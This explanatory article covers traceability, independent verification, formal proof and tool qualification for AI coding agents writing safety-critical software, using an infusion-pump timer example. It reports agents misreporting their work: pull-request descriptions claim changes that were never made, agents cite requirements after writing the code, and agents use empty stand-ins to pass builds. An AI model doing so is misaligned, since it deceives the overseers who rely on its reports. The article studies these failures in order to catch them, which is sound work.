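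Schlathölter acknowledges that the method guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness". An agent can put trace(SRS_112) above a 60-second timer, or write new code with no reference at all, and the program will build either way. The only reported trial is on Schlathölter's own tool, which supports Java, C and C++ and would need qualification before use on safety-critical software. Schlathölter cites a survey of 55 practitioners in which 80% named cost as the main barrier to traceability. Generated elements reduce some of the upkeep, but somebody still has to add the references.

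The pump company could go further and generate the limit from the requirement. If the timer read its value from the element for SRS-112, revision C would change 60 to 30 at the next build, and the old test would fail at once. This works for numbers but not for behaviour that somebody has to program. A typing error in the requirement would also go straight into the pump's software.

### Links that a model recovers

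Old programs often have no links, or links that nobody has maintained. Language models can propose new ones by reading the requirements and the code. Precision is the share of proposed links that are right, and recall is the share of real links that the model finds. With TP for correct links proposed, FP for wrong links proposed and FN for real links missed:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

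In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on three Java projects whose real links were already recorded: a tourism system, a healthcare system and a drone control system. The table gives each method's average precision and recall across the three projects, and the number of links it proposed for the drone project, which has 393 real links.

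| Method | Precision | Recall | Links proposed for the drone project | Correct ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the 20 most similar files, then ask the model about each | 43.6% | 42.3% | 206 | 95 |
| One agent reads the whole program | 17.8% | 80.9% | 1,499 | 274 |
| A critic questions the agent's links and another agent revises them | 26.9% | 66.5% | 670 | 192 |
| Two agents argue for and against links and a third decides | 24.5% | 71.0% | 752 | 198 |

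Most of the single agent's advantage in recall comes from its prompt. The search method used a cautious prompt, while the other three used prompts that instructed the model to prefer wrong links to missed ones. With the cautious prompt, the single agent's recall was only 50.4%, at 43.5% precision. The search method also limits recall because it gives the model only the top 20 files. Even a perfect model would have reached an average recall of only 59.5%.

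Banerjee and colleagues value recall over precision because finding a missed link can mean searching everything again. On the drone project, an engineer using the single agent would reject more than four links for every one kept, and 119 real links would still be missing. Reviewing the agent's links is much less work than checking all 10,488 possible requirement-file pairs, but an auditor could not conclude from that review that the links are complete. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do better.

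Higher accuracy would not expose the error in the pump's timer, because recovery looks for code that belongs to a requirement, whether or not the code complies. A model would be correct to link SRS-112 to the timer, even with the wrong value of 60. Recovery is more useful for finding code that nobody has linked to a requirement. After approving revision C, an engineer could ask for every file that implements a blockage alarm, and might discover a second copy of the timer.

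Recovering trace links between levels of requirements would help too, since an outdated low-level requirement can mislead an agent as easily as outdated code. *Requirements Traceability Link Recovery via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hey, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets. The best setup, with the older model GPT-4o, averaged 49.7% precision and 45.8% recall.

The wording of the requirements and the code also affects the results. The tourism project's comments had been poorly translated from Italian, and one stated the opposite of what its code did. Banerjee and colleagues found that such comments could mislead the single agent, which used them to work out the code's behaviour. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, looked for 28 supposed defects in 189 descriptions of what users do with a system. Descriptions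 that contained implementation details were easier to link, although engineers usually count such details as a defect. A requirement copied from the code would presumably be among the easiest to link, so a close match is poor evidence that the requirement came first.

*R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove false links by making the model justify them. The model breaks a requirement into its intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and scores each against the matching aspect of the code. It then explains the link, and a further check adjusts the score according to how well the explanation fits the requirement. On five datasets, this improved F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by an average of 7.4% over the strongest existing methods. But the further check does not compare the explanation with the code. If the model wrote that the pump's timer "sounds the alarm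 within 30 seconds", the explanation would fit SRS-112 and the link's score would rise, even if the code did not do this.

### Turning code back into requirements

Another approach compares the content of the requirements with that of the code. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, in *Detecting DTC Requirement-Implementation Inconsistencies Using LLMs* (2025), tried this on 89 C functions from the car industry that set diagnostic trouble codes, which record faults in a vehicle. Because many different programs can satisfy one requirement, the team translated the code into requirements rather than the reverse.

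Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, read each function and described it in five fields, such as the conditions for running the check and the actions to take. It compared these fields with the documented requirement and gave each a similarity score from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, the requirement specifies an engine temperature above 90 but the code tests for one above 95, the same kind of error as the pump's. The researchers averaged the scores for each function, and experts decided which functions actually departed from their requirements.

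| Average similarity | Functions | Inconsistent with their requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 31 | 14 |
| Above 0.75 | 55 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 100% for the lowest group and "over 75%" for the middle one, although 14 of 31 is 45%. They don't report recall because they had no independent answer key, but the counts allow a rough estimate. Flagging only the functions below 0.6 would find 3 of the 17 inconsistent ones, with 100% precision and 18% recall. Flagging everything up to 0.75 would give 50% precision and 100% recall.

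An engineer could therefore read 34 functions instead of 89 and find all 17 problems. This result probably overstates how well the method would do elsewhere. The researchers chose the 0.6 threshold after seeing the results for the same functions, and recall is perfect only if the experts missed no problems in the other 55.

Averaging is a serious weakness for safety limits. If four of the five fields matched perfectly and the alarm limit scored zero, the average would be 0.8, and the pump's timer would still be placed in the group that looks consistent. Zhang and colleagues warn about this and recommend giving riskier fields more weight. A low score for an alarm limit should be enough on its own to raise a flag.

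The method also needs a lot of preparation. The team's first attempt failed because the code and the requirements used such different terms. It worked once the industrial partner supplied a naming convention that tied each function to its requirement and experts helped expand the abbreviations. This knowledge helped more than switching to newer models. The comparison therefore depends on having links already, which fits Schlathölter's suggestion that models should judge whether linked code plausibly meets its requirement instead of searching a whole program for links. A comparison against revision C, with field-by-field flags, would have a good chance of catching the 60-second timer.

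### A proposal: four checks on an agent's changes

The four checks below are proposals based on the rules in DO-178C and IEC 62304 for baselines, trace links, derived requirements and tests. Neither standard prescribes the checks in this form, and no published study has tested them as a set.

A trace link should expire when the requirement or the artifact it connects changes. Each link would record which versions of the two a reviewer last compared. If either has changed since, a script would mark the link as suspect until somebody compares them again. This avoids the problem with ReqToCode's dates, because an unrelated edit to the timer can't make the link look current. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for system models. Its links record the version and location of each element, so a tool can work out what a changed requirement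 affects.

The main drawback of expiring links is false alarms. If revision C reissued a 300-page document to change one number, every link to it would become suspect, so each requirement needs its own revision. The coding agent may recommend that a reviewer clear a link, but it shouldn't clear the link itself.

Every changed line should either cite a requirement or belong to a derived requirement that the agent declares with a reason. One citation can cover a whole function, and the script can skip formatting and comments. The rule reveals features that nobody asked for and values that the agent chose. However, it doesn't cover unchanged lines, and it gives an agent an incentive to cite the nearest plausible requirement. Somebody also has to read the declarations, so a team might apply the rule only to code that affects safety.

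The agent should report each conflict it finds, naming the sources and their revisions, which one it followed, and why. This takes very little effort, but it works only if the agent notices the conflict and mentions it. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex CLI rarely mentioned conflicts until they asked for a list. A script can catch some omissions by comparing the report with the suspect links. If the agent edits or calls code with a suspect link and leaves that link out of the report, the change should fail the check.

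Finally, a script should check that each expected value in a test appears in the requirement the test cites, and send any that don't to a reviewer. It should search only that requirement, because a long specification is almost certain to contain a 60 somewhere. It has to convert units, since 30 seconds may appear as 30,000 milliseconds, and allow for boundary tests at 29 and 31 seconds. It should also flag tests that import the expected value from the program. A test that reads the limit from the pump's code and checks that the alarm sounds at that moment would pass whatever the limit was.

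The scan would have found the outdated value of 30 days in Eisele's cart tests. It is less suited to calculations such as drug doses, because many correct results never appear in a requirement and reviewers would have to dismiss each one.

The table shows how the four checks apply to the agent's work on low-flow mode, assuming the pump's existing timer and test have links to SRS-112, revision B.

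| Check | The agent calls the old timer | The agent copies the timer into a new file |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring links | Catches the 60 seconds, because the links still name revision B | Catches the original, but not the copy if the agent links it to revision C |
| Source for every changed line | Misses the number, because the line containing it hasn't changed | Makes the agent cite a source for the copied 60, and a reviewer finds 30 in SRS-112 |
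| Conflict report | Catches it if the agent read both revision C and the timer, and reported the difference | The same |
| Scan of expected values | Catches it, because the old test expects 60 and SRS-112 contains only 30 | Catches it in the old test, and in any new test that also expects 60 |

Expiring links and the scan catch the old timer even if the agent reports nothing. They could have caught it on the day the company approved revision C, before any agent started work, and both need little more than a script once the links exist. A company with limited time should start with them. Eisele finds that most agents gradually shift their attention from a written specification to the code and fail to update the document, so the build system should run these checks instead of the agent.

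All four can also raise a flag when the code is right and the requirement is out of date. The engineer then has to correct SRS-112 rather than the code.

### Links added after the fact

An agent could write the code from any source, then search the specification for the requirement that fits best and cite its number. The link would look the same as one from an agent that had started with the requirement. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent that learns the build fails without citations will tend to supply them, much as the agents porting Bun used empty stand-ins to get the program to compile.

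Agents usually describe their own work accurately, but not always. Gong, Pinna and colleagues examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026). They found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In 45.4% of the 432 partial or complete mismatches they classified by hand, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made.

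The 1.7% is a rough estimate. In a hand-checked sample, the automatic measure found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. It relies on clues such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files, so it could not have detected a description that specified a 30-second alarm when the code waited 60 seconds.

The harness can provide better evidence of what the agent read by logging every tool call in order. If the agent cites revision C, but the log shows that it never opened the document and nobody put the text in the prompt, the citation has no basis in the current requirement. A log that shows the agent opening the document first is weaker evidence, since agents sometimes read a requirement and depart from it anyway.

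A team can also ask the agent for the links before it writes the code. Before opening any source file, the agent would list the applicable requirements and the values they set, and the harness would store the list where the agent couldn't edit it. For the pump, an entry might be "SRS-112, revision C, 30 seconds". If the finished timer used 60, it wouldn't match the agent's earlier record. *TraceDev* (2026) describes agents that build links from requirements to design to code as they work. Its links don't yet include tests, and an error in a link can carry over into the code.

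Seeding faults in the code can expose trace links to tests that don't verify the requirement. If a test verifies SRS-112 through its linked code, it should fail when a fault is added to the part of that code that implements the requirement. If it still passes, either the test is too weak or the link is wrong. This method doesn't find outdated links, however. The pump's old test detects changes to the timer, so it would fail as expected and its link would appear valid.

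Another model could recover the trace links without seeing the agent's list, and a script could compare the two lists. At the 80.9% recall that Banerjee and colleagues measured, the second model would miss about one true link in five, so a missing match would be a reason to look at the code but wouldn't prove that the agent's link was false.

For program code, it often matters little whether the agent added the link before or after writing the code. If the timer is set to 30 seconds and a reviewer confirms that against revision C, patients get the same protection either way. The order matters more for tests, because an expected value taken from the program isn't independent evidence. An agent could relabel the pump's old test "SRS-112, revision C" and clear the suspect link, but the test's expected value would still be 60 seconds. The scan of expected values would catch that mismatch but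 not a vaguer test, such as one that checks only that the alarm eventually sounds, so a reviewer still has to read the test beside the requirement.

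## Does an independent verifier find what the agent missed?

A second agent could compare each test with its requirement at very little cost. But it might not notice anything the first agent missed, since both would be reading the same specification and may have been trained on much of the same text.

### Programs that fail together

An agent may write code to pass its tests rather than to meet the specification, or build the same misreading of the specification into both the code and the tests. Sion and April add that even an agent that reads the specification correctly tests only the behaviour it thought of, so a later change could break untested behaviour without any test failing.

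A separate verifier helps most if its errors don't overlap with the agent's, but people working separately often make overlapping errors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, which students at two universities had written separately from one specification, on a million test inputs. They wanted to check whether the programs failed independently, as assumed in N-version programming, where several programs do the same job and the majority answer wins. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

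Eckhardt and Lee had already worked out why this should be expected. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that one program fails is E[θ], and the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If programs failed independently, the probability that two fail together would be only E[θ]². The actual probability exceeds this by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard enough for half of all programmers to get it wrong, and that nobody gets the rest wrong. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, which is 100 times as many.

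An ambiguous requirement can create such a hard input, since many readers will misinterpret it in the same way. Language models also share hard inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Using different models made the programs more diverse, but they still failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A second opinion that isn't fully independent can still be useful, but two agents that agree about SRS-112 provide less than twice the evidence of one.

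### Separating the verifier from the builder

Sion and April propose dividing the work between a builder, which writes the program, and a verifier, which gathers evidence about it. They distinguish four gaps between what people need and what the program does in use. The pump examples are invented.

| Gap | Lies between | Pump example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The need and the specification | 30 seconds is too long for some drugs | A person approves what the verifier must demonstrate |
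| Conformance | The specification and the program | The timer waits 60 seconds | The verifier's tests |
| Evaluation | The builder's visible tests and the specification | No test blocks the tube in low-flow mode | The verifier withholds its tests from the builder |
| Model | The assumed environment and the real one | Nobody is near enough to hear the alarm | Incidents in use lead to new checks |

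Testing against the specification can close only the conformance gap. Withholding the tests from the builder closes the evaluation gap, because it cannot tailor its code to tests it has never seen. Sion and April leave the requirement and model gaps to people and to experience with the product.

Before anyone writes code, a person approves a Verification Contract. For each requirement, it lists the claims the verifier must test, the evidence it must produce and any open questions. The entry for SRS-112 might include boundary tests in both modes and an open question about what the limit should be at low flow. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code, so people can still read it when an agent writes more code than they can review.

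Verification then has two phases. In the first, the verifier sees the specification and the program's interface, such as the names of its functions, but not the code behind them. It writes tests, which nobody may change afterwards. In the second phase, it reads the code and adds tests for weak spots it finds there. It also deliberately introduces faults into the program and writes tests for those that its earlier tests missed.

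When a test fails, the verifier sends the builder the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement that the program violated. It doesn't send the test itself, because the builder could then tailor the code to pass it, or a repair, because that would make the verifier a second builder.

### Forty-six seeded faults

Sion and April tested the two phases on three small Python services, each with ten requirements. They wrote the first service, which handles documents and payments. Two AI models not otherwise used in the study wrote the others, which handle room bookings and equipment loans. The services had 14, 17 and 15 seeded faults, respectively. Every fault went undetected by a small set of visible tests but failed a hidden set. The verifiers received the specification directly, without a Verification Contract, so the study evaluates only part of the framework.

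Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A second session of the same model, which could not see the builder's conversation, acted as the verifier. The researchers then ran every set of tests on the faulty versions. They also looked for false oracles, which are tests that reject a correct program because the verifier misread the specification.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Tests with false oracles |
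|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| A verifier that saw only the specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| A verifier that saw the specification and the code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| A verifier that worked in both phases | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, working in both phases | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The two-phase Claude verifier did better than the builder on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. Its advantage came entirely from two of the services. On equipment loans, the builder and all the Claude verifiers detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

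The difference came from faults involving details that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, the payment service uses an idempotency key to recognise a repeated request, so that a customer who tries again doesn't pay twice. The specification required the key to belong to the user rather than to one login session. The builder did this in every run but never tested it. With two faults of this kind in five runs each, the builder's tests detected none out of ten, while the two-phase verifier's tests detected six.

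GPT-5.5, which comes from a different provider, did worse than the two-phase Claude verifier on 13 faults and better on none, so changing the provider doesn't guarantee better verification. Mixing models could still help, because the study compared only one pair. GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester, and it also used about 70,000 tokens per service, against 126,000 for Claude.

A larger limitation is that the builder made no real errors. Its finished programs passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs. The seeded faults therefore measure how well the tests would protect correct code from a later mistake. They don't show whether the verifier would have caught the builder misreading a requirement, which is the failure the pump company would worry about most.

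### Correct programs that the verifier blocked

Sion and April also examined what would happen if a single failed test blocked a release. All 15 programs were correct, so every block was a mistake. The two-phase Claude verifier blocked 14 of them, while the builder's own tests blocked none.

Of the 323 verifier tests that had first looked invalid, 282 crashed because the researchers' harness called every test function without arguments. These tests needed a list of values to check, so they crashed on any program, including the correct reference version. In one run, the builder worked out what was wrong and left its code alone. No builder damaged a correct program in response to a bad test.

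Once Sion and April ran those tests properly, the two-phase verifier still blocked eight of the 15 programs. Even a low rate of false oracles can cause this, because one is enough to block a program. If 0.7% of tests are wrong and the errors are independent, a set of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰). Most of the false oracles required behaviour that the specification had left open. A person needs to see which tests the builder disputes and why, because a bare pass or fail would block about half of all correct releases in the 100-test example.

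### Hiding the old code

None of these services contained legacy code, so the study doesn't test the pump's problem directly. The builder started from a specification and a few correct tests. The program the verifier saw in its second phase was correct, so reading it could do little harm. The verifier that saw the code from the start even detected slightly more faults than the one that saw only the specification.

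The code in an old repository may be wrong, and the models that Konstantinou and colleagues tested judged expected results less accurately after seeing faulty code. A verifier that has never seen the pump's 60-second timer cannot copy that number into a test that enforces the fault.

Verifiers may also raise more questions about the specification when they start without the code. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The Claude verifiers that started without the code raised this question in eight of ten runs. Neither the builder nor the verifier that had the code from the start raised it, perhaps because the code already contained an answer. For the pump, the equivalent question is which limit applies at low flow. GPT-5.5 also started without the code but never raised any of the five points, so a lack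 of questions is poor evidence that a specification is complete.

Telling an agent to write tests from requirements doesn't ensure that it will ignore the code. AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes an experiment by Tony Aiello, a product manager at the company, which sells programming tools for safety-critical software. He had an agent write requirements for an old drone-control service and then write tests from them. He hadn't told it not to look at the C++ code, so it read the code, which influenced the tests.

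The pump company would have to prevent the verifier from reading the old program, for example by running the verifier in a folder that doesn't contain it. The folder should also omit the old test, low-level requirements based on revision B, and any instruction file that an agent drafted from the code. Even the interface can reveal the number if a function has a default value of 60.

Hiding the code doesn't protect against an outdated specification, so the verifier's report should still name the revision it used.

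### Contracts that a prover can check

Even good tests cover only the inputs somebody chose, while a proof can cover every possible input for some properties. SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, lets developers attach a contract to each function. The contract can contain a precondition, which must hold when the function is called, and a postcondition, which must hold when it returns. The tool GNATprove tries to prove that the code satisfies the postcondition whenever the precondition holds.

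It also checks the callers. In an example from IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019), a procedure replaces one character in a text, and its precondition requires the chosen position to exist. For a five-character text, the tool proves that a call with position 2 is safe and reports a possible error in a call with position 10.

A contract for the pump's alarm might look like this:

```
function Alarm_On (Blocked_Ms : Natural) return Boolean
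  with Post => (if Blocked_Ms >= 30_000 then Alarm_On'Result);
```

The second line requires the alarm to be on whenever the tube has been blocked for at least 30,000 milliseconds. If the code still compares the time with 60,000, the proof fails because the code violates the contract for a blockage of 45,000 milliseconds, even if no one thought to test that duration.

The example also shows how easily a contract can leave something out. A function that always returned "true" would satisfy this one, and the pump's alarm would never stop. The company would need another condition to rule out false alarms. It would also need a separate contract for the code that measures how long the tube has been blocked, since this one assumes that measurement is correct.

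AdaCore distinguishes several levels of assurance in SPARK, and not all of them concern what the program is supposed to do. Code at the Silver level has no run-time errors, such as numbers too large for their type. The tool proves that functions do what their contracts require only at the Gold level. A 60-second timer could easily reach Silver even if the specification called for a different duration.

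### Proofs of code that agents write

Agents are taking over much of the proof work that used to require a great deal of expert time. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, and GNATprove completed 49,280 individual proof steps. One encryption component took about six hours of human supervision. Philipp estimates that a junior SPARK developer would have needed six weeks, though this is a single, informal comparison.

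Aiello's experiment at AdaCore shows how proof can help find bugs that an agent copies from old code. After writing the tests, the agent rewrote the drone service in SPARK, and Aiello compared the two versions on the same inputs. Where they differed, the agent usually changed the new version to match the old one, and so copied the old program's bugs. One of these could give a camera's view of the ground an almost infinite or even negative width. The comparison accepted these results because both programs agreed. The attempt to prove the new version to SPARK's Silver level failed, which led Aiello to the bugs.

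That is an advantage over differential testing, but it depended on the kind of bug. An absurd width can cause a run-time error, but a 60-second limit is an ordinary number, so only a contract based on revision C would expose the pump's fault.

Aiello concludes that people need to review only the public functions and their contracts carefully, and can skim the rest. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* describes how GNAT Foundry, which the company presented in November 2026, combines AI code generation with SPARK proofs. The company has an obvious interest in this approach. In its later work on a simulated Mars rover, an agent proved the absence of run-time errors by itself and wrote the Gold contracts, but had mixed results in proving those contracts.

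*Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The system starts from requirements in English. An agent translates each requirement into a contract in GUMBO, a formal language, and then generates code. Separate tools try to prove that the code satisfies the contracts. If a proof fails, the tools send an error report back to an agent, which can make a limited number of repairs.

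The team found that a general coding agent, at the first step, could not finish a single block of contracts in over half an hour. They then extracted translation rules from examples that had already passed verification. One rule turns "if this condition holds, the output shall have this value" into a formal assumption and a guarantee, and attaches the requirement's identifier and page number. Under another, the agent stores the previous output when something is required to stay unchanged.

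With these rules, the system turned 37 pages of text, tables and figures into more than 40 contracts for a standard example, the controls of an incubator for newborn babies. Tahat and colleagues report that the code passed every proof. They describe one proof of concept in a slide presentation and give no independent measure of how often a contract matched the English requirement.

### What the proof leaves open

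A formal contract adds a link to Zave and Jackson's chain. With F for the contract, the pump company now needs three things:

P ⊨ F

F ⊨ S

S ∧ W ⊨ R

The prover establishes that the program satisfies the contract, but it cannot establish that the contract matches S, because S is written in ordinary language and somebody has to judge what it means. If an agent copied 60,000 from the old timer into the contract, the prover would still confirm that the program and the contract agree.

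Philipp found two defects in code that had passed every proof. In the first, a function for the encryption method FrodoKEM packed two bits into each number at every security setting, which was correct only for the weakest. The code also passed the official tests for the weakest setting, and the error appeared only when it was run against the test data for the stronger ones.

The second defect was in a program for SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four items in a fixed order. The agent swapped the middle two:

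| Source | Order of the items |
|---|---|
| The SSH standard | K, H, X, session identifier |
| The agent's code | K, X, H, session identifier |

When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, an established implementation, the two computers still completed their initial exchange, which didn't depend on the order, but the first encrypted message failed. Nobody had stated the correct order as a property to prove, so the prover didn't check it.

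The proofs for both components covered only run-time errors. The defects therefore show that "fully proved" means little until somebody explains which properties were proved, not that detailed contracts fail. They also show the value of evidence from outside the project, such as official test data and a program that other people wrote. For the pump, an engineer could provide such evidence by testing it with a blocked tube and a stopwatch.

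Agents can help translate requirements, but the translation still needs checking. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, used models that are now old to turn written aerospace requirements into conditions that a tool could check, and the models occasionally misread the requirements. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. A sensible precaution is to have one agent write the contract from revision C without seeing the timer, and another write the code.

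### The case for a human reviewer

Some organisations don't accept an agent as the independent verifier. The quality plan for MOOSE, a simulation framework used in nuclear research, requires an independent human reviewer. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) hold that no agentic system can meet this requirement, including one designed to criticise another agent's work. Agents may still check a change before the human review.

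Bhave and colleagues also treat the person who directs an agent as the author of its code. The nuclear quality standard behind the plan requires someone other than the originator to verify the software, so a developer who has an agent write the code cannot also be its independent reviewer. DO-178C's independence rules serve a similar purpose.

An error in their own project supports the rule. They asked an agent to reproduce a published model of how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, escapes from a damaged ceramic. The original paper had left out a term for the tritium that escapes as heat repairs the damage, and the agent left it out too. The program therefore overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and extensive testing found the mistake after automated checks alone had missed it. A second agent working only from that paper could easily have written tests from the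 same incomplete equation.

An agent with a second textbook, or better knowledge of the physics, might also have found this error, so this one case doesn't prove that only a person could have caught it. People also miss many errors. Bhave and colleagues cite an analysis of a 2025 machine-learning conference that found more than 100 invented citations in 53 accepted papers, all of which had passed several reviewers. A reviewer who has to read everything an agent produces will soon start skimming.

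The stronger argument is that the engineer who signed revision C has knowledge and authority that an agent lacks, so her time is best spent on the few matters that need her. For example, in GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, people agree on what the software should do, a prover checks the code against what they agreed, and tests cover what the prover cannot.

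NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists*, part of its SPARK process, likewise mark the items that inherently need a person, and the reviewer must have the requirements as well as the code. For the pump, the engineer would compare the contract and the expected test results with SRS-112, then settle any test that the builder disputed. She should do this before looking at the timer, because she too might find 60 seconds reasonable.

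## How can a team test the agent itself before relying on it?

The engineer's time is limited, so the pump company may want an agent to replace some of her checks. To justify that, it needs evidence about the agent as well as the code. Avionics companies produce such evidence through tool qualification under DO-330, a standard that accompanies DO-178C. The FAA applies DO-330's objectives wherever a project needs them. A medical device doesn't have to follow DO-330, but the standard's approach is useful because the amount of evidence it requires depends on which checks the company gives up.

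### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is meant to ensure that the tool gives "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it replaces, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

If somebody verifies a tool's output, that verification already provides the necessary confidence, and the tool needs no qualification. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper without official force from an industry user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, gives the compiler as an example. A compiler could easily introduce an error, but the company tests the compiled program.

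For other tools, DO-178C has three criteria. The criterion that applies to a tool and the software's level determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its output becomes part of the software, so it could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
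| 2 | It automates verification and could miss an error, and the company uses its result to reduce or skip some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | It could miss an error, but replaces only the activity it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. According to the Forum's paper, most tools are at TQL-5.

Criteria 2 and 3 differ in how the company uses the tool's result. Suppose a tool searches the pump's code for calculations that could overflow. If it replaces only an engineer's search for overflows, it falls under criterion 3. If the company also skips some tests because the tool found nothing, criterion 2 applies. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and that a company using criterion 2 removes one. At levels A and B, the tool must therefore reach TQL-4,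 which requires a description of everything the tool does and evidence that it complies. A company that can't get this information may qualify the tool at TQL-5 instead, but then it has to keep the filter it would have removed.

### Where coding and verifying agents fall

A coding agent falls under criterion 1 because the code it writes becomes part of the product. If a company stopped verifying that code in level A software, the agent would need TQL-1. As long as the company does all the verification DO-178C requires, the agent needs no qualification, just like the compiler.

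The verification has to be independent of the tool, though, so tests the agent wrote for its own code aren't enough. The Forum's paper predates coding agents and doesn't settle whether a second session of the same model would count as independent. Since models often fail on the same inputs, a cautious company would assume it wouldn't.

The criterion for a verifying agent depends on its job:

- If it replaces an engineer's comparison of the code with the requirements, it falls under criterion 3.
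- If the company also drops some tests because the agent reported no problems, it falls under criterion 2.
- If it repairs the code it is checking, it falls under criterion 1.

Verifying the output of such an agent can take as long as doing the work without it. Suppose the agent reads 200 functions and flags three. An engineer who reads those three can confirm the flags, but she learns nothing about the other 197. The Forum for Aeronautical Software states that independent verification has to include confirming the activity that the tool replaced, so she would have to read all 200. The company can avoid this by using the agent as an extra check and claiming no credit for it, in which case the agent needs no qualification.

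### Why language models are hard to qualify

At TQL-4 and above, the tool's requirements must describe all its functions. Pothon adds that they should identify the ways the tool can fail and define how it responds. Nobody could write such requirements for a general language model, because its abilities come from training rather than from a design.

Seres (2025), in the slides *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs" and therefore recommends keeping a trace of everything a model generates and recording whether somebody has reviewed it. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells a product for this purpose. The slides don't distinguish between DO-330's five tool qualification levels.

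TQL-5 is less clearly out of reach, because it requires no evidence about the tool's development. The company writes down what it needs the tool to do, then tests it in the environment where the tool will be used. A company could in principle put a verifying agent under criterion 3 through this process, but there are two obstacles.

An agent's output varies between runs, unlike that of a conventional code checker, which will find the same error in the same file every time. An agent that finds an error on one run may miss it on the next, so the company needs to test it over many runs and decide what failure rate it will accept.

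The second obstacle is that agents keep changing. Qualification covers a particular tool in a particular environment, and Pothon gives a workstation upgrade as an example of a change that calls for renewing the qualification. For an agent, a new model, a new version of the harness or an edited instruction file could matter far more than a new workstation. A provider may release several models during one project.

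Ordinary scripts have neither problem, and an agent can write them. A script that marks trace links as suspect falls under criterion 3 if it replaces only an engineer's search for outdated links, so TQL-5 would be enough. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009* explains that a tool used to build another tool needs qualification only if the tool being built is at TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies the first tool's output. The company could therefore qualify the script without qualifying the agent that wrote it. This is a good reason to use scripts for as much of the checking as possible and verifying agents only for questions that need judgement.

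### What regulators have said about AI that writes software

The question is already practical. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes an engineer who designs and develops software with the company's Code Assistant, one of more than 70 generative AI applications there. But regulators have written much more about AI inside the product than about AI used to build it.

The FAA's clearest statement is its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which makes companies responsible for their products and their evidence of compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It treats AI as a tool that cannot be held accountable. It gives high priority to research into language models for software development, testing and traceability. The FAA thinks such models might do this work more reliably than people, but warns that they can invent material or fail to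 meet some criteria.

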